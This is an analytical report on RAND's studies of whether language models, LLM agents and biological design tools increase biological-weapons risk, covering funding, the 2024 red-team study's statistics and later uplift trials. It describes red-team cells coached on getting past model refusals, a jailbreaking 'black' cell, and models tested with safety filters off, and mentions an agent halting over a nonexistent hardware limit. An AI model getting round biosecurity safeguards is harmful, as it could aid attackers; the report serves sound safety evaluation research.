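# RAND's research on AI, biological weapons risk and biological design tools

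## RAND and the two kinds of AI it studies in biology

RAND is a nonprofit policy research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It grew out of a 1940s project for the US Air Force and still does most of its work for the American government, on subjects from defence planning to health care. Since 2023 its researchers have also studied whether artificial intelligence makes biological attacks easier. They look at two kinds of AI. The first is the large language model, the general-purpose system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The second is specialised software for biological research, much of which learns from protein and genome sequences rather than text. The two kinds pose different dangers, and the rules that might limit those dangers also differ, so a finding about chatbots is weak evidence about the specialised software.

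Two parts of RAND do most of this work. The Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) belongs to the Global and Emerging Risks division and succeeded two earlier centres, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. RAND lists the intersection of AI and biotechnology among CAST's research areas, and CAST runs a joint risk evaluation project with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. RAND Europe concentrates on the biological software. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index, which rates such software by its potential for misuse. A continuously updated successor is being built, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

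RAND's work on AI and biological weapons consists of reports by named authors who do not all agree. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, concluded that the language models of summer 2023 were not capable enough to help plan such an attack. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey later asserted in the title of a RAND paper that contemporary AI models increase the risk, and Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*. Steph Guerra, one of Lee's co-authors, sounded less alarmed in August 2026, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), saying that capabilities are advancing very fast, "but luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Some of the difference is due to timing, as the models tested changed a great deal between Mouton,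 Lucas and Guest (2024) and Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), both of which Ella Guest co-wrote.

### Who pays for the research

RAND took in $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *How We're Funded*. Federal agencies supplied about 71 per cent of that, gifts and foundations about a fifth, and private companies $2.9 million. RAND's work on AI and biology relies unusually heavily on philanthropy. Mouton and his co-authors funded their 2024 study with gifts and RAND's own operating income. Lee and colleagues name their donors, who include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving.

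Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker that treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its published gifts to RAND include $5.5 million in April 2023, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and $10.5 million that October, listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, could spend both sums at his discretion, and he put them into policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China centre and research funds. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* lists a later gift more relevant to this report, $6 million in August 2024 for one of the two centres that became CAST.

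Critics objected to this money early on. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Fortune by Lazzaro, 2023). That December, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, above all for Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress six weeks before Biden signed it. Cruz also noted that a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations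 for some provisions.

The letter is partisan. Much of it concerns alleged censorship of social media, and it wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies. The part about the executive order is better supported, since Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped draft the order.

RAND answers such worries with a standing declaration, printed in Lee and colleagues' report, that clients, donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". The 2024 study offers some support for this, since donors alarmed about AI are unlikely to have wanted its null result. But that is a single case, and the declaration covers only findings and recommendations. A donor can shape a field without influencing any conclusion, by paying for research on one danger and not another. Awkwardly, Mouton and colleagues also presented their study as furthering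 the testing aims of an order that other people at RAND had helped to write. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but it does mean that they have to be judged on their methods.

### What goes in and what comes out

A language model takes in text and produces text, including computer code. It can explain a concept, summarise papers or suggest why an experiment failed, in words suited to the person asking.

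A biological tool works on biological data. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. ESM3, a protein model that Lee and colleagues used in their tests, can propose proteins that do not occur in nature, because it takes partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function and fills in the rest. Tools that propose or evaluate new designs are called biological design tools. Lee and colleagues distinguish them from software that only displays or annotates existing biological data, which they think does not remove the main obstacles to making a weapon.

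The output of a design tool is of little use to a beginner. Somebody has to know which tool to choose and how to format the data, and then has to make the molecule and find out whether it works. This is where the usual contrast between the two kinds of AI comes from. The Oxford researcher Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gave it its standard form, and Mouton and colleagues list his paper first among the works that prompted their own study. (Open Philanthropy, as it happens, also funded his doctorate.)

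Sandbrink argues that without either kind of AI, few people can obtain dangerous biological agents and fewer still could cause harm on a large scale. In his account, language models give more people access to existing capabilities, because a chatbot can pull together scattered sources, put them in plain terms and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. Design tools alone leave the number of capable people roughly unchanged but increase the worst harm those people could do. Design tools might also make biological weapons more attractive to governments that once found them too unpredictable to use. With both kinds of AI, the larger group of people could cause this greater harm.

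Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative, and he did not expect the two categories to stay separate. He expected language models to serve as a plain-language interface to design tools, and thought that a language model with further training on biological data might one day be the most powerful design tool. He also said that design tools could lower barriers by themselves if their designs came to work at the first attempt, with no laboratory testing. *Global Risk Index*, a January 2026 presentation for RAND Europe (Zakaria, 2026), described the boundary as already blurred, with definitions and benchmarks lagging behind. The contrast therefore applies best to each kind of AI used alone, and much less to an LLM agent, a language model that can operate other software and might run a design tool for someone who could not run it themselves.

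### Why rules for chatbots fit design tools badly

Most AI safety rules were made with language models in mind. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that scan its inputs and outputs. Zakaria argues that these measures do not suit design tools, whose main danger is faster development of new biological capabilities rather than harmful text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon has to say something about what they want, but a design tool's user can enter a protein sequence without stating a purpose, and a vaccine researcher might enter the same sequence.

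Zakaria's other reasons concern how people build and share these tools. Many need only modest computing power and openly available data, so export controls on advanced chips, which can slow the training of a frontier language model, may not affect them. Developers often release the tools as open source, and nobody can recall a tool once others have copied it. The developers are also widely scattered, which makes it harder for a regulator to bring them together than the few makers of the leading chatbots. Zakaria counts 76 countries where developers built the 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index survey, and 24 for the 57 most advanced.

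*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, a paper from November 2023, made the points about computing power and open release before RAND Europe did. It also proposed managing access and assessing risk in ways designed for these tools. John Halstead of GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, took the point about computing power further in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. Governments tend to write rules that apply above a threshold of training computation, because the amount of computation is a good guide to a chatbot's capability. Halstead doubts that this is true of biological tools, which do such different jobs that a small one might be dangerous and a large one harmless.

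Biden's executive order shows the difficulty. Section 4, which RAND staff reportedly helped to draft, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That was a thousand times lower than the threshold for general-purpose models, yet Halstead found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but anyone drafting a replacement will face the same problem.

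Halstead adds that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, is fairly safe with a chatbot because the testers mostly check whether it passes on knowledge that experts already have. With a design tool, a successful test might produce a dangerous design that nobody had before, and confirming that the design worked could require making it. He therefore recommends that governments begin with reviews of the published literature, an approach he credits to researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND's partner on the Global Risk Index.

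The proposed remedies deserve the same scepticism. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that general-purpose AI may increasingly be able to approximate some functions of restricted tools from public material. If so, restricting a tool to vetted users would be a weaker substitute for a refusal than it seems, and the two kinds of AI will need different rules, each written with the other in mind.

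### Uplift, and what to compare it with

The main question is how much AI adds. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Uplift therefore depends on what those other resources are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone can answer 10 of 100 technical questions from memory, 60 with a search engine, and 63 with a search engine and a chatbot. The last setup gains 53 questions over memory alone, but if the person would have had the search engine anyway, the uplift from the chatbot is only 3.

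The smaller figure is the relevant one for a would-be attacker, since anyone who can use a chatbot can also search the internet. Sandbrink made this point about an exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and found worrying information about pandemic agents. No second group searched the internet for the same information, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had contributed. This was a common complaint in 2023. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay criticizing a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open-source language models, traced most of the paper's evidence on biological risk to a single experiment with no control group.

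Uplift has limits as a measure. It varies with the person, because a chatbot that teaches a novice a great deal may teach a virologist nothing. Low uplift also doesn't mean low risk, since Halstead points out that thousands of people can already create viruses without any AI. Lee and colleagues gave biological software tasks to seven language models, which tested what the models can do by themselves. That capability may or may not give a person uplift over what they could do with a web browser.

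RAND's first publication on the subject, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), was limited by the lack of a baseline. Released on 16 October 2023, it presented preliminary findings from a red-team exercise. Language models had not given the testers explicit instructions for making a weapon, but they had provided guidance that could help in planning an attack. The researchers had not yet scored plans made with a model against plans made without one, and they left the operational impact to future research.

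The press still took the preliminary report as a warning. Fast Company Middle East wrote that AI could fill in what bad actors did not know, "and that could be all the help they need". The article quoted a remark by Mouton and colleagues that past attacks which failed for lack of information might succeed with AI, which was the hypothesis they had set out to test. Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* still lists the report as "early evidence on LLM dual-use risks". Mouton and colleagues later called it a methodology report. In January 2024, they published the scored comparison with an internet-only group under the same main title and found no statistically significant difference.

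## The 2024 red-team study: design, scores and limits

The comparison published in January 2024 used twelve teams, which Mouton and colleagues called cells. The three researchers in each cell played non-state attackers and had to write an operational plan for a biological attack. Four cells could use only the internet, four could also use LLM A, and four could also use LLM B. Both were language models from summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues did not name them because they did not want individual examples to colour readers' views of a particular product.

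The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic radical group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for another country's army. Each scenario specified the attackers' aims and resources. Three cells worked on each scenario, one with only the internet and the others with one model each, and these assignments were random. This design meant that the cells using a particular model could not score well merely because they had easier scenarios.

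The cells had seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the work. Each cell was recommended to have a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Cells could not use printed material, the dark web or sources in languages other than English. Every cell received a short introduction to working with a language model, including advice on getting past refusals.

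In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the evidence by researchers from AI companies and universities, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) credit the study with adding the internet baseline that earlier work lacked. They also point out that no cell had access to a model but not the internet. Such a cell might have shown more about what information the models could provide on their own, but little about uplift.

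### From two scores to one

Eight experts judged the plans, four on biological feasibility and four on operational feasibility. They scored the plans from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 meant untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The judges first scored the plans separately, then met for two days and followed the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert opinion that RAND developed during the Cold War. For each plan, the judge who gave the lowest score explained why, the judge who gave the highest score replied, and the others added new points. Everyone then submitted a final score.

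Of the eight judges, two worked for RAND and two for Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that helped to design the exercise. All the role-players came from the same two organisations, so these four judges were marking colleagues' work. This does not obviously favour either side of the comparison, but it makes the study less independent than one would expect with eight judges. Peppin and colleagues note that Gryphon was also involved in most of the other early studies of this kind.

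The main measure, the viability score, is the geometric mean of a plan's two feasibility scores (the square root of their product). In an example from Mouton and colleagues, a plan with scores of 3.75 and 2.75 has a viability score of 3.21, slightly below the ordinary average of 3.25.

The geometric mean falls further below the ordinary average when the two scores are far apart, which is why the study used it. An attack needs both workable biology and a workable operation. A plan that scores 5 and 1 has the same ordinary average as one that scores 3 and 3, but its geometric mean is 2.2 rather than 3. One cell with model A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, because it had built its operation on biological assumptions that the judges found confused or wrong. Its viability score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

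The choice hardly affects the overall result. The gap between the cells with and without a model is still 0.22 points when recalculated with ordinary averages.

### The scores

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

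The eight plans made with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 below the internet-only plans. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if access to a model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when that figure is below 5 per cent. Taken separately, model A was associated with a gain of 0.12 (p = 0.87) and model B with a loss of 0.56 (p = 0.25).

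No plan came close to satisfactory. The best of the twelve, at 5.11, was in the middle of the "problematic" range.

Plans made with a model scored 0.75 points lower on biology and 0.31 points higher on operations than plans made without one, but neither difference was statistically significant. The most suggestive result was model A's gain of 0.88 points on operations (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues thought this gain might be random variation, and they could not tell from the chat logs whether the model had supplied the knowledge behind it.

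With so few cells, one unusual team can change the result substantially. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it was the only internet-only cell that scored lower than both model-assisted cells. Without scenario 4, the model-assisted cells' deficit grows from 0.22 to about 0.57.

### The three extra cells

Mouton and colleagues also ran three cells outside the main comparison, all of them on scenario 3 and all with a model. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans came lowest and third-lowest of all fifteen. (The published score for one of them, 1.25, looks like a slip, since its component scores of 3.00 and 1.25 give a geometric mean of 1.94. The ranking is the same either way.)

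No crimson cell worked without a model, so the study can't show whether the models helped these people. This is a serious gap. Sandbrink worried that chatbots would let more people attempt an attack, and those people would resemble the crimson cells more than the twelve main cells, which the study calls red cells. Each red cell had a biologist and a language model specialist.

The "black" cell was formed because other cells were having trouble with refusals. Its members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards but lacked biological or operational experience. They scored 5.24, the highest of the fifteen cells.

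The black cell's score is not comparable with the others. The cell started and finished late, only four judges read its plan, and they did not hold the discussion round, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would bring the black cell's score to about 4.7, behind the best plan from scenario 2 but still well ahead of the other plans in its own scenario. The score also does not show what a model can do without its safeguards. From the chat logs and conversations with the cell's members, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the plan's biology was good because the cell had read scientific papers diligently, and that the cell had not relied on the model for its central tactics either.

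The extra cells are most useful for showing how much the people mattered. Three cells used model B on scenario 3, and their published scores were 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. Average scores with and without a model differed by only 0.22, far less than that spread, and Mouton and colleagues accordingly named team composition as the greater source of variation. But this doesn't show that the models had no effect, because such large differences between teams could hide a modest one.

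### How much the null result can bear

Mouton and colleagues did not publish a margin of error for the 0.22, but their reported t-value of -0.49 is enough to calculate one. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error must be about 0.45, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about -1.2 to +0.8. The scores are therefore compatible with the models having made plans more than a point worse or most of a point better.

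The average internet-only plan would have needed about 3.5 more points to count as satisfactory, and the interval still excludes an improvement near that size. In this exercise, the models of summer 2023 did not turn poor plans into satisfactory ones. With twelve cells, the study could not determine whether they made poor plans slightly better.

According to the study, the sample was large enough to detect a change of approximately 1.0. A measured difference of about that size would have been statistically significant. But this slightly overstates what the study could detect, because if the models had truly added one point, the measured difference would have fallen short of significance about half the time.

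Mouton and colleagues add that a sample ten times larger would be needed to detect a difference of 0.22, but that estimate also looks low. By the same calculation from their published scores, a difference of 0.22 would become significant with about sixteen times the sample on the usual two-sided test, or about eleven times on a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only. Even with those samples, the study would have about a 50 per cent chance of missing a real effect of that size. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 33 times the sample, or nearly 400 cells.

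Later studies have used larger samples. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, collected attack plans from 527 people, 139 of them in biology, for a test that Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran on an unreleased model. They decided beforehand to count an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and reached a tenth of the scale. On RAND's scale a tenth is 0.8 points, which is the top of the confidence interval, so RAND's data are only just sufficient to exclude an effect of the size Gupta and colleagues would have considered material.

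Ella Guest, who wrote the RAND study with two colleagues, has since helped to examine its method. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run studies of human uplift, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants. RAND had only 45, grouped into fifteen cells, but it gave up numbers for depth. A cell could work on its plan for up to 240 hours, while Gupta and colleagues had each person plan alone in one or two sessions. Shorter and more standardised tasks would have made the cells easier to compare, but they would also have looked less like planning an attack.

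Other people have misread the direction of the result. A caption in the review by Peppin and colleagues describes all the studies with an internet baseline as finding a non-significant increase in risk, although RAND's estimate was a decrease. Walsh (2024) correctly observed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences in score might have been significant with many more participants, but a larger study with the same averages would have found that the models made the plans worse.

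A team with a language model can do worse than a team without one if it trusts the model's bad answers or spends hours checking them. Mouton and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants using a language model did much better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer on a task beyond the model's abilities.

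### Refusals, capability and the laboratory

The debriefs and chat logs suggest that something like this happened, at least with model B. It answered questions fairly readily, but in small pieces that the cells had to check. The cell that used it in scenario 1 told the researchers that it had obtained the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the twelve, so a cell's belief that a model helped is evidently poor evidence of uplift.

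The cells using Model A complained instead that it refused many detailed questions, particularly on biology, so they went back to search engines. One cell said that the model "just saves time".

The refusals limit what the study can show, because a model that declines to answer a question may well be capable of answering it. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023, but the exercise tested how useful two guarded products were to people who were mostly not experts at getting round the guards. It did not include models without safeguards or fine-tuned models, meaning ones trained further for a particular purpose. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that future versions of such models might be both more proficient and less restricted. Some of the answers in the logs were troubling,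 but they mirrored information that was already public.

This is harder to resolve because Mouton and colleagues did not name the models they tested. Walsh argued that naming them would have let others check whether the result held for similar models. The anonymity has also led to confusion. Gupta and colleagues, for example, describe the RAND study as a test of GPT-4, though Mouton and colleagues never said it was.

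The study scored plans and involved no laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues stress that information is only an early stage of an attack, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to cause harm. On that view, even a clear improvement in the plans would have exaggerated the danger. But a model that is of little use for writing a plan might still be of real use to someone whose experiment keeps failing, and the study could not measure that kind of help.

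Mouton and colleagues offered three possible reasons, besides the models' limits, for finding no difference. The role-players may have known too little to imitate real attackers, the design may have prevented realistic planning, or the task may be very hard. They pointed out that the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. For the third, they cited the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and the median number of deaths was zero. The biological attacks were about 0.02 per cent of the total, not the 0.0001 per cent printed in the study. This record suggests that such attacks have been difficult, but it can't show how difficult they would be for someone with a capable model.

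### What RAND told the public

RAND's press release for the study was titled "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack", according to the technology news site DailyAI. Walsh quoted the conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by non-state groups, and said it might be overstated because the exercise tested only the ability to produce a plan.

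He was right, and his remarks on sample size came close to a second problem. Failing to find a difference with twelve cells does not show that there is none. RAND's summaries of the study made stronger claims than the body did. In the body, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The abstract was a little firmer, stating that the models they examined "did not measurably change the operational risk" of an attack. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack".

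The press office was only partly to blame, because the study's own first key finding, about the capability frontier, is nearly as strong. RAND also included warnings about the future. The newsletter mentioned the need for continuing research, and DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that later models might close the knowledge gap even though today's had not. The study did not determine how far the task was beyond the models' abilities, so it gave no basis for estimating how long the result would hold.

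Even the word "current" was an overstatement, since the newest models in the exercise were already several months old when the press release appeared. Less than two years later, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), in which Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion about the models of their day.

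## Whether language models can replace expertise

The best-scoring plan in RAND's 2024 exercise owed more to its writers' diligent reading than to the model they used. Since then, RAND researchers have asked more directly whether AI can replace skill. Brent and McKelvey argue that much of the know-how needed for a biological weapon can be put into words, and that language models can already provide it. Lee and colleagues tested whether LLM agents can choose and run specialised software that a beginner could not run alone.

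### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people are usually thought to learn by doing, not from written instructions. A technician may see at a glance that a cell culture is failing but be unable to explain how. If making a biological weapon depends on such skill, a chatbot could answer many virology questions correctly and still be of little use to a novice. Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments have underestimated the danger because they relied on this assumption and on benchmarks that miss some of the ways AI helps people.

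Brent and McKelvey take their historical evidence from a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and from past efforts to document how to construct viruses. From these they derive "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, which a language model can describe. They questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. RAND concludes in its summary that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

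The Norwegian case is good evidence against the strong claim that nobody can do such work without hands-on training from others. But it is a single success, so it doesn't show how many people fail with the same instructions, and it involved chemistry rather than living material. It also involved no AI, which complicates Brent and McKelvey's argument, because the more a determined person can learn from existing documents, the less a model can add. Their argument requires know-how that can be put into words but that an attacker would not have found or understood without a model. Such know-how plausibly exists, because a chatbot, unlike a published paper, can answer a question about a failed experiment. But their dialogues don't measure it, because they had no internet-only comparison and the people asking the questions knew enough to judge the answers.

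In December 2024, by contrast, Peppin and colleagues had concluded that the available research suggested no immediate risk from the language models and biological tools of that time, although they also called that research speculative in many cases and still at an early stage. The two groups disagree about what should count as evidence. Brent and McKelvey treat accurate guidance as enough to show a raised risk, while Peppin and colleagues wanted tests of a whole route to harm. Progress in AI explains little of the difference, since Brent and McKelvey tested models that were already out when Peppin and colleagues wrote.

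Both papers call for better tests. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks built around their elements of success, though they concede in their June 2025 preprint that it may be too late for useful ones. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a RAND report published the same day by Persaud, Lee and colleagues, including McKelvey (2025), describes using software to grade models' biological knowledge and laboratory protocols, because human experts are slow and expensive. Cheaper grading makes it easier to keep up with new models, but the software grades only the text they produce.

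### From instructions to the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether people can carry out what a model describes in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The five tasks were modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

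Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Because only nine people succeeded, the trial could have missed a considerable difference between the groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate.

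More detailed measures favoured the group with access to models. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without them reached the step. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are compatible with a doubling of success but not with a tenfold increase.

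The chat logs help explain why the gain was so small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often proposed wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. People with models ordered their first materials sooner, but they didn't order the right ones more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

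This is mixed evidence for Brent and McKelvey's argument. Five people with no teacher and no chatbot finished the core tasks in eight weeks, so some people can acquire the necessary skill without either. But more than nine in ten people in each group failed, even with a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to obtain. YouTube's popularity with participants suggests some know-how is easier to show than to write down, although participants may also have failed because they lacked time or planned poorly.

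Brent and McKelvey worry that benchmarks give false comfort, but one benchmark would have led people to expect far more uplift in the laboratory than the trial found. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

### Agents that run biological software

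The gains are much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biological tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. Because the user can limit performance on tasks like these, it is important to know what an agent can do by itself.

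Lee and colleagues addressed that question in June 2026 with seven models. Four were closed models, which users can access only through the developer's service: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The other three, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

In the first test, agents with web access had to name a suitable biological tool for a job. There were 32 plain questions about what tools do and 29 scenarios built around a realistic and somewhat risky design goal. Each question came in an open-ended version and a multiple-choice version with 53 options, so guessing on the latter would rarely have worked. Six of the seven models scored above 80 per cent on the plain multiple-choice questions, and open-ended scores were only slightly lower. All seven did worse on the scenarios, where many scores fell between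 30 and 70 per cent. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. However, the scenarios were different questions, not the plain ones with context added, so they may simply have been harder.

The second test had two case studies. In one, agents had to reproduce calculations from a published tool that predicts which mutations help a viral protein escape antibodies. In the other, they had to use ESM3 to redesign a protein while keeping the parts essential to its function. Each agent had ten attempts at every version of a task.

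Most agents that accepted the first task could complete it, though not every time. When they failed, they had usually understood the software but made a single slip, such as a small calculation error. With ESM3, the best closed models did well on a harmless protein and the open-weight models were competitive with them, but all had some trouble handling the protein data. Grok often stopped because it wrongly assumed that its computer was too weak. Lee and colleagues suspect that a diligent user could correct many such failures without knowing the tool, but they did not test this.

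The researchers tested whether biological knowledge in the prompt helped agents, using more detailed prompts to stand in for more expert users. The most detailed prompts improved results for the harmless ESM3 protein, but for the viral protein, agents did worse as the detail increased, perhaps because the added information had little to do with their mistakes. Refusals by the strongest models make this pattern hard to interpret. Still, experts evidently can't count on getting better results from an agent just by giving it more biological information.

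Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of the tasks with viral proteins or were blocked by their developers' filters, so the results for those tasks show little about what two of the strongest models could do. Open-weight models refused far less often. Lee and colleagues call the refusals in the selection test a brittle defence, and the availability of capable open-weight models weakens it further.

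These results weaken Sandbrink's distinction between language models and design tools, because an agent that picks the tool, prepares the data and runs the code supplies some of the expertise that beginners lack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent can do this by making existing capabilities easier to access, without advancing biology.

It is unclear how much easier the agents make these tools to use, because the tasks were simple by design. Lee and colleagues had already downloaded the tools and installed the supporting software. The ESM3 task asked for one candidate protein, whereas real design work produces many, filters them and tests the survivors in a laboratory. Scoring covered whether the agent had used the right functions and whether the output passed basic checks, but not whether the protein would work. The study had no human comparison group. It also left out users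 who correct the agent along the way or try to get past its refusals, and Lee and colleagues think it may underestimate the risk for that reason.

RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), by Kyle Brady, Jeffrey Lee and colleagues, examined the step from a digital design to physical DNA. According to a summary of the study, eight agents had to design DNA segments, interact with a benchtop synthesiser (a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory) and write laboratory protocols. Performance varied, but every model produced biologically coherent segments in some attempts. These agents came closer to laboratory work than those in Lee and colleagues' tests. Even with a coherent design and a written protocol, however, a person would still have to do the work that most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed to complete.

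### Does the 2024 result still hold?

RAND's null result concerned plans written with the models of summer 2023 and should no longer be used to describe current models. Zhang and colleagues' results alone show that models now greatly increase what novices can do on a computer. It is less clear whether they also lead to better attack plans, and some public accounts have claimed more than the evidence supports.

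*An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, published by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in July 2026, states that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. It cites no trial for this claim, but the basis is probably a 2025 trial by Anthropic, which Gupta and colleagues list with improvements of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. If that is the source, the Commission's claim about "trials" rests largely on one developer's test of its own models. That trial also measured planning, so its results are no reason to expect the same gain in a laboratory.

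Gupta and colleagues' own planning study found no material uplift in biology. Its participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Experts rated the instruction in 19 per cent of the model-assisted biology plans as equal to an expert's or better, but the plans as a whole did not improve enough to meet the study's strict standard. A model had to help both people writing a plan from scratch and people revising one they had already made, so helping only one group would have counted as no material uplift. Another developer's model might have done better.

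A small trial in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is weaker evidence. Twenty novices wrote plans with either Reflection's own Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3, and the company found no significant difference. It concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but comparing two models can't establish that, since both might have helped equally.

Trials of people with more training may be a better guide to the danger. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit in cell culture, but nearly all their participants were beginners. Each of RAND's main cells in 2024 included someone with experience in biology, so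 trials with trained biologists are in some ways more comparable to RAND's work.

Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview and described them in April 2026 in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests. In one, biologists wrote a protocol for making a difficult but already published virus, and their results were better than those achieved with earlier models. In the other, people with doctorates in biology tried to construct a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, which is close to RAND's baseline. This comparison is sensible for measuring how much AI has added since then, but it would overstate what one new model adds for someone who already has access to others.

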